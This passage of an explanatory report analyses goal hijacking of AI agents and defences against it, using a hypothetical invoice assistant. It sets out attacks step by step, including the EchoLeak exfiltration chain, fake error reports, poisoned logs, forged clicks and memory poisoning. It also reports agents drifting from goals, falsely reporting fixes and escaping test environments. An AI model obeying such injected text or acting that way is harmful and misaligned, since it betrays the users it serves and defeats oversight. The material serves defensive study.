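- Memory poisoning saves false preferences that later excuse a harmful action.

A single injection contains the attacker's whole demand, so the agent has a good chance of noticing that the demand is unrelated to its task. In task injection, the attacker makes the demand seem related. For example, if a user asks for a calendar entry and the attacker wants the agent to send an email, the attacker first gives the agent a reason to search the mailbox, after which sending an email looks like a natural next step. In objective drifting, the attacker may never state a demand. A shopping agent told to find the cheapest product might instead read page after page suggesting that a certain brand matters more than price.

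In AgentLAB, one language model plans the attack, another writes the text and revises it in response to the agent's behaviour, and a third judges whether the attack has worked. The table compares single injections with the two gradual methods.

| Model | Single injection | Task injection | Objective drifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | 93.1% | 92.2% |
| Llama-3.1 | 50.7% | 86.8% | 67.4% |
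| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% | 15.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.3% |

GPT-5.1 almost always resisted a direct order, but its objective drifted in nearly three-quarters of cases. The drift tests used different tasks, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to take seriously. A company that tested its assistant only with direct orders could badly overestimate its resistance to hijacking.

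However, the comparison exaggerates the effect of length, because the single injection was a fixed message from 2024, while the gradual attacks used custom text revised during the attack. When Jiang and colleagues varied the number of turns and the amount of revision separately, extra turns raised the success rate more steeply than extra revision did. So length seems to matter, but the table can't show how much of the difference is due to length.

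The attacker also sees what the agent does and can change what it reads next. Someone who emails invoices can do little of this, but the owner of a fake supplier portal can do more, because they can see in the portal's logs which pages the assistant has opened and edit the next one.

In tests by Jiang and colleagues, a small classifier trained to spot malicious instructions cut the success of objective drifting against GPT-5.1 from 73.7% to 7.8%. This suggests that the individual pieces of the attack are not as harmless-looking as the researchers describe, since the classifier could hardly have worked so well if they had looked like ordinary product descriptions. It was much less effective against memory poisoning, cutting its success only from 51.3% to 38.5%. Repeating the user's request at every round cut the success of objective drifting against GPT-5.1 to 31.0%, so the attack may work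 partly because the original request loses influence over a long session.

### Goal drift without an attacker

Agents can also depart from a goal when nobody is trying to hijack them. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt set one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The agents then received news articles and emails from stakeholders that encouraged a competing goal, such as profit, but contained no direct instruction to switch goals.

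Arike and colleagues compared each agent with the same agent under no pressure. If φ is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its assigned goal, the drift score is

max(0, φ_baseline − φ_pressure)

An agent that invests 80% of its budget in line with its goal without pressure, and 60% under pressure, has a drift score of 0.2. When the prompt only stated that the goal was profit, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted most. Describing profit in the prompt as the agent's "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift.

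In another test, the agent pursued profit for a while as a means to its real goal, then had to switch back. Even with a stronger prompt, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted substantially, and the drift grew with the time spent on the temporary goal. Agents were worse at selling the old investments than at choosing new ones. Arike and colleagues suggest that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier actions. Filling the context with meaningless text of the same length had little effect, while replacing the agent's earlier replies with nonsense increased the drift. The explanation is tentative because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

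In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test on newer models and found almost no drift over 30 steps. They then had each model take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept pursuing the wrong goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient across the stock-trading tests. Most models recovered much better in a simulated emergency room, where the agent only had to put patients in order, so the effect depends heavily on the task.

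Inherited drift may let an attack outlast the text that caused it. If an email misleads the invoice assistant in its first few payments, the record of those payments stays in the context and may influence later ones. Menon and colleagues didn't test this with an attacker. They found that a model's tendency to follow the system prompt over a user's conflicting instruction poorly predicted its resistance to drift. Qwen3-235B did fairly well on that test but drifted readily, so training a model to rank its instructions may not be enough to prevent drift.

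In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a standing rule and 12 tasks in a row, and put comments in the code that argued against the rule. When the rule favoured speed and the comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini went from no violations to breaking the rule in every run by the ninth task. When these were reversed, it hardly drifted. An attacker with access to the code could exploit this by inventing a security concern. The false supplier portal's warning about outdated bank details works in the same way.

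### Telling hijacking from ordinary failure

In these drift experiments, researchers pressured the agent with text written to change its behaviour. If an outsider sent the same emails to a real investment fund for the same purpose, it would be an attack. The agent's behaviour can be identical in both cases, which differ in who wrote the text and why. Jiang and colleagues cite Arike and colleagues' work as the basis for objective drifting.

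Agents can also fail without any persuasion. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether an agent's rules survive when software condenses a long session into a summary, as Codex does. Each agent had a rule, such as a ban on purchases above $100, and later received a request that would break it. With the full history in view, none of the seven models broke a rule. After one summary, they broke one 30% of the time, because the summary had often left the rule out. Chen made the summaries very short, and longer ones preserved more rules. Rules in the system prompt survived, but those in user messages, memory entries and tool results often didn't.

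Chen also tested attackers who tried to get the rule left out, either by flooding the session with text or by planting an instruction to the summariser. Agents then broke the rules 26% and 28% of the time, slightly less often than with no attacker. By Bayes' rule, seeing a violation should change an investigator's odds of an attack by the ratio

P(violation | attack) / P(violation | no attack) = 0.28 / 0.30 ≈ 0.93

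An investigator who thought an attack was 10% likely before seeing the violation should think it about 9% likely afterwards, so the violation is almost no evidence either way. Stronger attacks would change this estimate, since an optimised version raised violations from 0% to 65% on a model that had resisted the fixed version.

Investigators can learn more by rerunning the task with one thing changed. Xu and colleagues could attribute the risky tool choices to memory because the same agents behaved safely without the planted entry. Suppose the invoice assistant pays a Harlow invoice that nobody approved. The company could copy the session into a test environment, delete the note that Harlow's invoices need no approval, and rerun the task several times. If the assistant no longer makes the payment, the note was probably the cause. The company would still need a record of where the note came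 from to learn whether an attacker planted it.

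## What has happened to deployed agents

Laboratory tests can show that an agent is vulnerable, but not that anyone has attacked the agents people use. Evidence about deployed agents comes in three grades. The first is demonstrations, in which researchers attack a live product, normally through their own accounts, and report the weakness to the vendor. The second is surveys of the web that find hostile content planted for AI systems to read, whether or not an agent has ever obeyed it. The third and highest grade is an attack with real victims. Demonstrations are plentiful and well documented. The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 had a real victim, but is a doubtful example of goal hijacking.

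### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and Teams chats. Only employees can use it, but anyone can send an employee an email. In January 2025, the research group Aim Labs told Microsoft that one such email could make Copilot send a company's data to a stranger. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, sets out the attack:

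1. The attacker sends an email whose instructions seem to be for the employee. It never mentions Copilot or AI, so Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions lets it through.
2. The email is long, and repeats the instructions under headings such as a guide to HR questions or to leave of absence. Each heading gives Copilot another reason to retrieve the email when an employee asks about that topic.
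3. The employee asks such a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with the company's own documents.
4. The instructions tell the reader to take the most sensitive information available and add it to the end of a web address that the attacker controls.
5. Copilot includes that address in its answer as the location of an image. Microsoft's filter removed ordinary links to outside sites, but missed a less common format that puts the address on a separate line, like a footnote.
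6. The employee's browser tries to load the image. It accepts images only from approved sites, so the attacker goes through an approved Microsoft Teams address that will fetch any other page on request. The secret reaches the attacker's server as part of that request.

The email also included an instruction never to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot left the email out of its answer. The employee would have noticed at most a broken image, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025).

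Copilot's objective was to answer the employee's question. During one answer, the attack added a second objective, collecting secrets for an outsider, which is hijacking in the narrow sense. Copilot could read whatever the employee could read, but it could not send email. The attack worked because writing an answer could also send data. Nobody had to approve the leak, since displaying an answer doesn't normally require permission.

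An invoice assistant that can only read emails and write reports could put a false line in a report. EchoLeak shows that it could also leak the contents of the mailbox if the manager's screen loads images from web addresses the assistant has written.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after the report, and customers didn't have to do anything. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that the flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and that Microsoft said nobody had exploited it. Microsoft was probably better placed to know than most vendors, because every leak through the Teams address passed through its own systems. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips footnote-style links and embedded images from outside content. They also mention new options to keep outside emails away from Copilot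 in some situations, which would make it less useful to anyone who deals with customers or suppliers.

There is no evidence that anyone used EchoLeak to steal data, so Reddy and Gujral overstate the case when they call it the first known weaponisation of prompt injection to steal data from a production system. Willison (2025) described it as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. He attributes all of these attacks to the same combination of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send information out. Ravia makes the narrower and more convincing claim that EchoLeak needed an ordinary question and no click, whereas in earlier attacks the user had to point the assistant at the hostile item or the attacker could extract only very limited data.

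### Demonstrations in the summer of 2026

Copilot could only answer questions. Researchers have since demonstrated attacks on agents that can run code, change a company's internet settings or save notes for later. The table compares four of these attacks, all published between June and August 2026.

| Attack | Channel | What the user wanted | What the agent did | Authority it used | Was a person asked first? |
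|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake error reports | Result from an error-tracking tool | A software error fixed | Ran the testers' code | The developer's privileges on the developer's computer | No |
| Forged clicks | An apparent user request | Nothing | Read email, documents and calendar | Access to the user's accounts | Yes by default, but not in hands-off mode |
| False memories | Email | Everyday help with an inbox | Saved the sender's instructions | Writing to its own memory | No |
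| Poisoned logs | Result from a firewall's log | A review of blocked requests | Redirected web and email traffic | Permission to edit the domain's settings | No, the agent reported afterwards |

#### Fake error reports

Sentry is a service that collects error reports from websites. Each website's code contains a public key for submitting reports, so anyone can copy the key and submit a false report. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes a false report whose "Resolution" section looked like Sentry's own advice and contained an instruction to run a particular software package. When a developer asked a coding agent, such as Claude Code or Cursor, to look into recent errors, the agent ran the package.

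Tenet found 2,388 organisations with exposed keys and says that more than 100 agents acted on its false errors. It calls this controlled testing, but the agents belonged to more than 100 companies, including a Fortune 100 technology firm, according to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*. The result is therefore better evidence than a laboratory success rate that companies run vulnerable agents. The two figures don't give a success rate, because some organisations with exposed keys may not have had an agent connected to Sentry, or a developer who asked the agent about errors while the false report was there.

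The test code did no damage, though a malicious package could have exposed passwords and cloud credentials. After Tenet reported the problem on June 3, Sentry added a filter that blocks the specific text used in the demonstration, according to Hackread's *Agentjacking*. An attacker who rewords that text would probably get past the filter.

#### Poisoned logs

In August, Tenet demonstrated an attack that reaches an agent through a firewall's log. The attacker sends a website a request that Cloudflare's firewall is sure to block, with a message in the field that normally identifies the browser. When the firewall blocks the request, it copies that field into its log. Later, an analyst asks an agent to review the blocked requests, and the agent mistakes the message for a security finding with a recommended repair. The agent carries out the repair, which points the company's DNS records (the public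 directory entries that direct its web and email traffic) to the attacker, and then reports that it has resolved the issue.

Tenet, quoted in SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, says the attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code. If that means nine of ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports that the model was Claude Sonnet 4.6 and that at least 48 organisations had a set-up that might be susceptible. Churchill (2026), in *The firewall blocked the attack*, calls this "a live pattern with names attached", though the companies named have a risky configuration and have not been attacked.

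The company would lose its web traffic in either case, but whether the agent's objective changed depends on what the analyst asked for. If the analyst asked it only to review the log, rewriting the DNS records was a new objective that nobody had given it. If the analyst asked it to review the log and fix any problems, the agent was still pursuing its original objective but was wrong about what needed fixing.

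The invoice assistant could encounter a similar attack. The company's spam filter might block a hostile email but list its subject line in a daily summary sent to the accounts mailbox. The assistant would then read the attacker's words in a message from the company's own security software.

Tenet also passed an attack from one commercial agent to another. Sentry's AI agent, Seer, read a false error report and presented the attacker's fix as its own finding. Cursor accepted that finding and ran the code. Researchers had warned about this kind of spread between agents, though Tenet doesn't appear to have measured how often it works. In a separate laboratory test, Tenet had one AI session attack another, and each refusal revealed wording the target would accept.

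The researchers said they had reported everything and the vendors had fixed what they could. They said the platforms can't fix the underlying weakness themselves, because it lies in agents that read outsiders' text and can act on it. Tenet's free tool for Claude Code and Cursor blocks outbound network access by default and requires a person to approve every command. Tenet argues that the real solution is to monitor agents as they run. It sells such monitoring, so buyers have reason to want independent evidence for that claim.

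#### The July findings

The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) describes four pieces of research as attacks on agents. Only two of them involved redirecting an agent that was already running.

Manifold Security found a way to start tasks in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, without the user. The assistant has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks, but it doesn't check whether the click is real. Another browser extension can forge the click with six lines of code. Rules about which text an agent should obey don't stop this attack, because the request seems to come from the user, whom the agent is supposed to obey.

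In the default mode, the user must click an approval box before the forged task runs, but in "Act without asking" mode it runs silently. Manifold showed only that the box appears, so the protection it gives depends on whether users read it. The Hacker News (2026) points out that the attack also needs a rogue extension that can already run code on Claude's website. In May, Anthropic limited outside callers to the fixed list of tasks, but Manifold says the gap was still open eight releases later.

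The second team sent emails to an inbox they had connected to an agent. In more than half of cases, the agent saved the sender's instructions to its long-term memory without telling the user. The attacker had no more access than a stranger who emails the invoice assistant, so this result is more relevant to the company than experiments where the attacker writes to memory directly. But Pulipaka and colleagues found that agents save false memories much more often than they act on them.

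Katie Paxton-Fear and two colleagues at Semgrep, a software security company, trained a freely available model to write code with a hidden security hole. They needed only ten training examples, about an hour and less than £75. Because this kind of attack alters the model before it is deployed, no hostile text has to reach the model while it works, and a company can't catch the attack by monitoring what the model reads.

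The fourth study, by PromptArmor, tracked 2,517 connectors, which link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail. It found no attacks, but 931 of the connectors changed within six weeks. Vendors rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions in that time. Dropbox's connector grew from eight tools to 24, four of which can destroy data. A company's June review of its invoice assistant's tools might therefore have been out of date by August.

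### Hostile content in the wild

SecurityWeek reports that Google's threat intelligence staff searched Common Crawl, an archive of billions of public web pages, for known patterns of injected instructions, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false positives. Most of the instructions they describe were pranks, helpful guidance for AI systems, or attempts to keep agents away or improve a site's search ranking, rather than attempts to take over an agent. The search-ranking instructions resemble the email asking AI readers to call Harlow Paper a valued partner.

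Some pages were malicious. One set of instructions was meant to delete all the files on the user's computer, although Google thought it was unlikely to work. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google as finding mostly individual website owners who seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks, and who hadn't adopted the advanced techniques in recent research.

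Malicious content rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The increase is hard to interpret without the starting number, since a rise from 100 pages to 132 would be far less alarming than a rise from 1 million to 1.32 million. Two measurements three months apart are also too few to establish a trend.

The security company Forcepoint also looked for such content. Neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. But Forcepoint found the same injection templates on several domains, which it takes as a sign of organised tooling. That is plausible, but pranksters copying from each other could also explain it.

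A search for known patterns will miss some of the most dangerous text. The EchoLeak email didn't mention AI, and a web page written in the same style could easily pass for instructions to a human reader. Common Crawl also contains no private mailboxes, error reports or firewall logs, the channels used in most of the demonstrations above. The survey results are therefore weak evidence about what arrives in the invoice assistant's mailbox.

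Counting the pages that contain instructions for AI systems doesn't show why someone wrote them. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that site owners, contributors and adversaries can all embed instructions in a page. A site owner may have a fair reason to tell AI systems to leave, but the same instruction is sabotage when a stranger adds it to a competitor's page.

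### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance after months of preparation, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026). Muncaster (2026) attributes the theft to North Korean hackers in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*. The hackers first used a fake job interview, then a tampered developer tool, and then one of Binance's internal AI tools, according to Constantin (2026) in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*.

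Accounts of Binance's findings describe the AI tool as "used" or "compromised". Either word could refer to two quite different events:

- The hackers took over an employee's access and gave the tool orders in that employee's name. The tool did what an authorised user seemed to want.
- The hackers planted text that the tool read while it was working for a real employee, and this text redirected it.

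Only the second possibility resembles the attacks on Copilot and the coding agents. The first would fit a literal definition of goal hijacking, since nobody at Binance set the objective, but it is closer to stealing a password. Detecting injected instructions would not have helped, because the tool would have received the orders through its normal user channel.

These descriptions don't establish whether the hackers used stolen access or tricked the tool through an injection. Stolen access seems somewhat more likely. The hackers had already compromised an employee's computer, according to Betz (2026), in *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto*, so they may not have needed to trick the tool. After the theft, Binance rebuilt systems and revoked credentials connected with the affected engineers, according to Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal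 AI tool used in $6.3bn*. That response is consistent with stolen access, but a careful company would do the same after an injection. A record of what the tool read and whose session its orders came from would show which happened.

The AI tool was only one step in the theft, so the whole $6.34 billion should not be attributed to it. Fraudsters were using fake interviews and tampered software long before companies had agents, and the hackers might have reached the money without the tool, though perhaps more slowly.

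Binance's co-chief executive, Richard Teng, said that the company had replenished 98% of the affected assets.

### Agents that broke in without a hijacker

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Fortune (2026) calls them rogue agents and reports that many cybersecurity experts want companies to treat AI agents much like potentially rogue employees. According to the blogger dwmkerr, similar cases involving Anthropic and Meta followed.

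An agent can do serious harm without reading any hostile text. Suppose the finance manager asks the invoice assistant to practise payments with a dummy bank account, but the account is actually the real one. The assistant would send real money while doing the task it was given. An injection filter would have nothing to detect. Comparing the payments with the manager's request might not help either, because the manager did ask for payments. The check would also need to identify the real account.

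The UK's AI Security Institute has also reported on models that took unsanctioned actions during cybersecurity tests. According to dwmkerr, the models submitted malicious changes to a software project, created fake maintainer accounts and tried to poison the context of other agents. An agent that nobody has hijacked may therefore try to hijack others, so a company that finds hostile text in its assistant's mailbox can no longer assume that a person decided to put it there.

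### What case reports can't measure

Suppose all the agents in use read *R* items in a year, a share *h* of those items is hostile, and each hostile item succeeds with probability *p*. If somebody notices and publishes a share *d* of the successful hijacks, the number of known cases is

*K* = *R* × *h* × *p* × *d*

Laboratory tests estimate *p* for particular attacks and models, and Google's survey gives some evidence about *h* for public web pages. Case reports supply only *K*. Ten known cases could mean that ten hijacks happened and all became known, or that 10,000 happened and one in a thousand became known. Demonstrations don't belong in *K*, because researchers caused them. Their number also depends partly on how many security companies are looking for attacks to publicise.

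Three cases suggest that *d* is low. The EchoLeak email contained an instruction telling Copilot not to mention the email, the agent that changed the DNS records reported the issue resolved, and the agent with the false memory gave no warning. Failed attempts are probably even less visible, since agents often ignore hostile text without flagging it, and researchers have more reason to publish an attack that works than one that doesn't.

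Even a known incident can be hard to reconstruct. Outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents had six days to go through more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). They relied heavily on AI, and believed the agent helping them was honest but had no way to confirm it. They focused mostly on one week in July, although OpenAI's teams had seen signs of agents leaving their test environments as early as May. Few companies that use an invoice assistant would have comparable records or the staff to read them.

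The cases that come to light are unlikely to be typical. If the assistant pays Harlow's invoice into the wrong account, Harlow will eventually complain that it hasn't been paid. But if the assistant leaks a copy of the mailbox, it may still pay every invoice correctly, and the company has no particular reason to investigate.

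## Limiting what an agent can pursue by design

An attacker who misleads a model can still fail if the surrounding software blocks the resulting action. For example, a rule that payments may go only to ledger accounts still applies when text in an invoice leads the assistant to conclude that company policy requires a transfer to a "reserve account".

Defences that try to stop attackers from fooling the model have a poor record. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, reports that adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 published defences they tested. About 500 people competing for $20,000 defeated all 12 defences. PIGuard, the filter that greatly reduced DeepSeek-v4-Pro's utility in AutoDojo's tests, stopped every fixed attack but only 29% of the automated adaptive ones.

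### OWASP's controls

OWASP recommends several controls against Agent Goal Hijack besides input filtering. Velida quotes these controls and applies them to Biotrackr, a small health assistant. OWASP says developers should lock the agent's system prompt, so that its goals and permitted actions are explicit and auditable, and change it only with human approval. They should also enforce least privilege by giving each tool only the access its job requires. OWASP also recommends monitoring, checking the agent's intent while it runs, and requiring human approval for high-impact actions.

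Biotrackr loads its system prompt once, at startup, from a configuration service that only administrators can edit. Its tools can read health data but not change it, and they return at most 50 records per page. Unit tests confirm that the tools reject malformed dates and oversized requests. Velida points out that these tests check individual controls and don't show whether the whole agent resists hijacking.

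Locking the system prompt doesn't stop a hijacker who adds text further down the same context, as the reserve-account invoice does. It does stop an insider from quietly rewriting the agent's goals, and it gives investigators a reliable record of what those goals were. Chen's experiments with summarised sessions also suggest that the system prompt is a good place for rules, since rules there survived when the software dropped others, but the experiments didn't test locking against an attacker. Checking the format of inputs has a similar weakness, because the attacker's bank account number is a valid account number.

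OWASP also promotes "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) describes as granting agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. This differs from least privilege, which limits what an agent can access. The company could apply least privilege by restricting payments to accounts in the ledger. It could apply least agency by replacing the assistant with a workflow that runs the same five stages every month and uses a model only to read the invoices. OpenAI similarly advises companies to limit an agent's authority to the task at hand and strengthen controls as the potential impact grows.

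Of these controls, least privilege has the best experimental support, because researchers have measured attack success rates with task-specific permissions in place. Locked prompts and least agency remain recommendations. Least agency would be hard to test as it stands, since it doesn't specify how much autonomy a task needs.

### The intent capsule

OWASP calls the intent capsule an emerging pattern and advises developers only to "evaluate" it. The capsule would bind the agent's declared goal, limits and context to each cycle of its loop in a signed envelope. The signature is a code computed from the envelope's contents with a secret key, so any change to the contents would make it invalid.

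For the invoice assistant, trusted software might sign a capsule at the start of the month's run. The capsule would contain the manager's request, a rule that payments may go only to accounts in the ledger, and an expiry time. Every tool call would have to include the capsule, and the payment tool would check the signature and the limits. A hijacked assistant couldn't alter the capsule undetected because it wouldn't have the signing key.

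The signature proves that nobody has changed the goal, not that an action serves it. A capsule containing only the manager's six words would still be valid for a payment to the false Harlow account, so the protection comes from limits precise enough for ordinary code to check.

Two systems from 2026 come close to this idea. In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026), a server issues an "intent certificate" that contains a fingerprint of the request, limits on resources and effects, and an expiry time. The server uses it to hide tools the request doesn't need, reject calls that exceed the limits, and send high-risk actions for review. The implementation's tests confirm that the code works as intended, including that one key can't use another key's certificate, but they don't measure how often an attacker would succeed. The certificate also records a classifier and a confidence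 level, because software has to interpret the request before anything can be signed. If the software misinterprets the request, the resulting certificate would still be valid.

*AGENTCAP* (2026) issues a separate signed token for each approved action. The agent proposes a tool call and declares its intent, and a policy then checks several conditions, all of which must hold:

- The tool is in the catalogue, and the declared intent is on its list of permitted purposes.
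- Protected inputs, such as a payment's recipient, come from an acceptable source.
- The agent is sufficiently trusted and already holds valid tokens for any actions that must come first.

The token expires quickly and works only for that action, agent and session. The declared intent is probably the weakest of these checks, because a hijacked agent could falsely declare that it was paying a supplier. The source check is harder to get around. With it, the policy can allow a payment the user requested but reject a recipient that came from a document the agent read.

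### Which capabilities to combine

Some rules limit which capabilities an agent can combine, whatever its task. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies the combination behind EchoLeak and similar attacks: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Vendors usually fix such flaws by blocking the route for external communication, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak.

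People who assemble their own agents can't rely on a vendor to do this. Willison argues that MCP encourages users to mix tools from different sources, so they may create the combination without noticing. GitHub's MCP server had all three capabilities by itself. It could read public issues that anyone can file, access private code, and create pull requests that exposed what it had read.

The trifecta covers only the theft of data. The reserve-account attack takes money and needn't reveal anything. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers both by widening the third capability to include changing the state of a system. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have at most two of these properties in one session:

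- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should operate only under supervision, through human approval or some other reliable check. The table compares Meta's hypothetical examples with what the company could do.

| Property restricted | Meta's example | Invoice assistant |
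|---|---|---|
| A | A coding agent that filters everything it reads by author | Pays from the ledger and never opens the mailbox |
| B | A research agent in a browser with no logged-in accounts | Reads invoices but has no access to the ledger or the bank |
| C | A travel assistant that asks before booking or paying | Prepares payments for staff to release |

OpenAI's Atlas browser has a "logged out mode" that lets the agent act without the user's credentials. This limits the agent's access to the user's accounts and private data.

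Willison welcomed the Rule of Two but objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as "safe", because an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without B would work in a sandbox or away from production systems. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reading answers the objection, but it makes B so broad that a developer has to judge which systems matter before applying the rule.

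A more practical objection is that useful agents often need all three properties. The invoice assistant reads strangers' emails, has access to the ledger and the bank account, and sends payments. Meta acknowledges that some highly sought-after uses are hard to fit into the rule, such as background processes where human approval would be disruptive or ineffective. Developers can use the rule to recognize the danger in these cases, but it doesn't give them a safe design.

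Meta allows an agent to switch between combinations. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Similarly, the company might have the agent read the mailbox in one session and make payments in a new one. But if the second session uses a list written in the first, that list may include text the suppliers wrote. A list of only invoice numbers to look up in the ledger would be much safer than one with descriptions and bank details.

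The trifecta and the Rule of Two both rest on an argument about what an attack needs, supported by a long record of incidents and demonstrations, but neither comes with experimental results. The argument is strong for data theft, because an agent can't leak data if it has no route for sending it out. However, the protection can fail if the developer overlooks a route, such as the image in a written answer that EchoLeak used.

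### Fixing the plan before reading

An agent can have all three properties and still be hard to redirect if it decides on its steps before it reads anything an outsider wrote. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the agent into two models. A privileged model has the tools and receives the user's request, while a quarantined model reads the untrusted content and has no tools. The privileged model receives only a placeholder for that content, such as "$email-summary-1", which ordinary software fills in later, so instructions hidden in the content never reach it.

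*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) identifies a gap in this pattern. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The assistant correctly plans to find the notes, extract the address, fetch the document and send it. But hostile text in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The assistant then follows its plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker. The email about Harlow's new bank account exploits the same gap.

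### CaMeL, step by step

Debenedetti and colleagues built CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, to close that gap. The name is short for "capabilities for machine learning". Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. The privileged model, or planner, receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted version of Python. It hasn't seen any untrusted content.
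2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from an email or document, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, or reader. The reader has no tools and must answer in a fixed format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it. A value derived from others inherits their tags, so an address extracted from an untrusted email is also untrusted.
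5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a short function that examines the tool, its inputs and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

CaMeL calls these tags "capabilities", though they describe a value, whereas Hardy's capabilities grant access to a file.

The division of labour also helps with cost and privacy. Extracting a fact is easier than writing a plan, so the reader can be a smaller model that runs on the user's own computer. In that case, the company that provides the planner never sees the emails.

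### The invoice assistant under a fixed plan

Asked to pay the month's approved supplier invoices, a planner might write something like this:

```
for email in search_mailbox("invoice"):
    invoice = ask_reader("Extract number, amount and account", email)
    if ledger_shows_approved(invoice.number):
        send_payment(account=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount)
```

The attacker's paragraph about a reserve account reaches only the reader. The program contains no line that makes an advance transfer, and the reader can't add one. An email also can't make this program forward the mailbox or edit the ledger.

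The attacker can still influence everything the reader returns. A fooled reader could return the reserve account as the one for an approved invoice, and the assistant would send the payment for that invoice there. An attacker who knew the number of an approved Harlow invoice could pass the approval check by quoting it in a new email with a false account, and ten such emails could produce ten payments. The program fixes which actions the assistant can take, but the emails in the mailbox determine how often it takes them and with what details.

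A policy on sources closes most of these gaps. Nikolaou and colleagues give this rule for sending money:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means the condition holds at every point of every possible run, and "tainted" means the value came from an untrusted source. Under this rule, the agent may send money only when neither the recipient nor the amount came from untrusted content.

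This rule would block every payment in the program above, since the account and the amount both come from emails. Looking up the account in the ledger by the supplier name on the invoice might not satisfy the rule either, because the name is tainted and a strict version of the inheritance rule also taints anything the program looks up with it. The strict version is useful because a hostile invoice could name a different genuine supplier.

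A program that satisfies the rule would start from the ledger instead:

```
for invoice in ledger_approved_invoices("this month"):
    send_payment(account=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount)
```

This works if the ledger includes amounts and the company marks it as a trusted source. The table compares how the two designs handle attacks from the accounts mailbox.

| Attack | First program, no source policy | Ledger program, with source policy |
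|---|---|---|
| An invoice asks for a transfer to a "reserve account" | No extra step, but a supplier's payment could go there | Blocked |
| An email gives a false bank account for Harlow | Succeeds if the reader returns that account | Blocked, unless the false number is in the ledger |
| A saved note claims that Harlow needs no approval | May succeed if the planner reads the note | Blocked if the ledger query returns only approved invoices |
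| An email asks AI readers to praise Harlow | Could affect a summary written by the reader | Could affect a summary, if the manager asks for one |

The safer program is also less useful. It never opens the mailbox, so it can't detect that a supplier has sent a corrected invoice. A person would have to find the correction and update the ledger, which is part of the work the company bought the assistant to do.

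#### Steering between permitted steps

A plan can include choices that depend on untrusted content. Suppose the manager adds, "Hold the payment if a supplier reports a problem with its account." The program then needs two branches, one that pays and one that waits, and an email determines which runs. Anyone who can impersonate Harlow could delay its payment.

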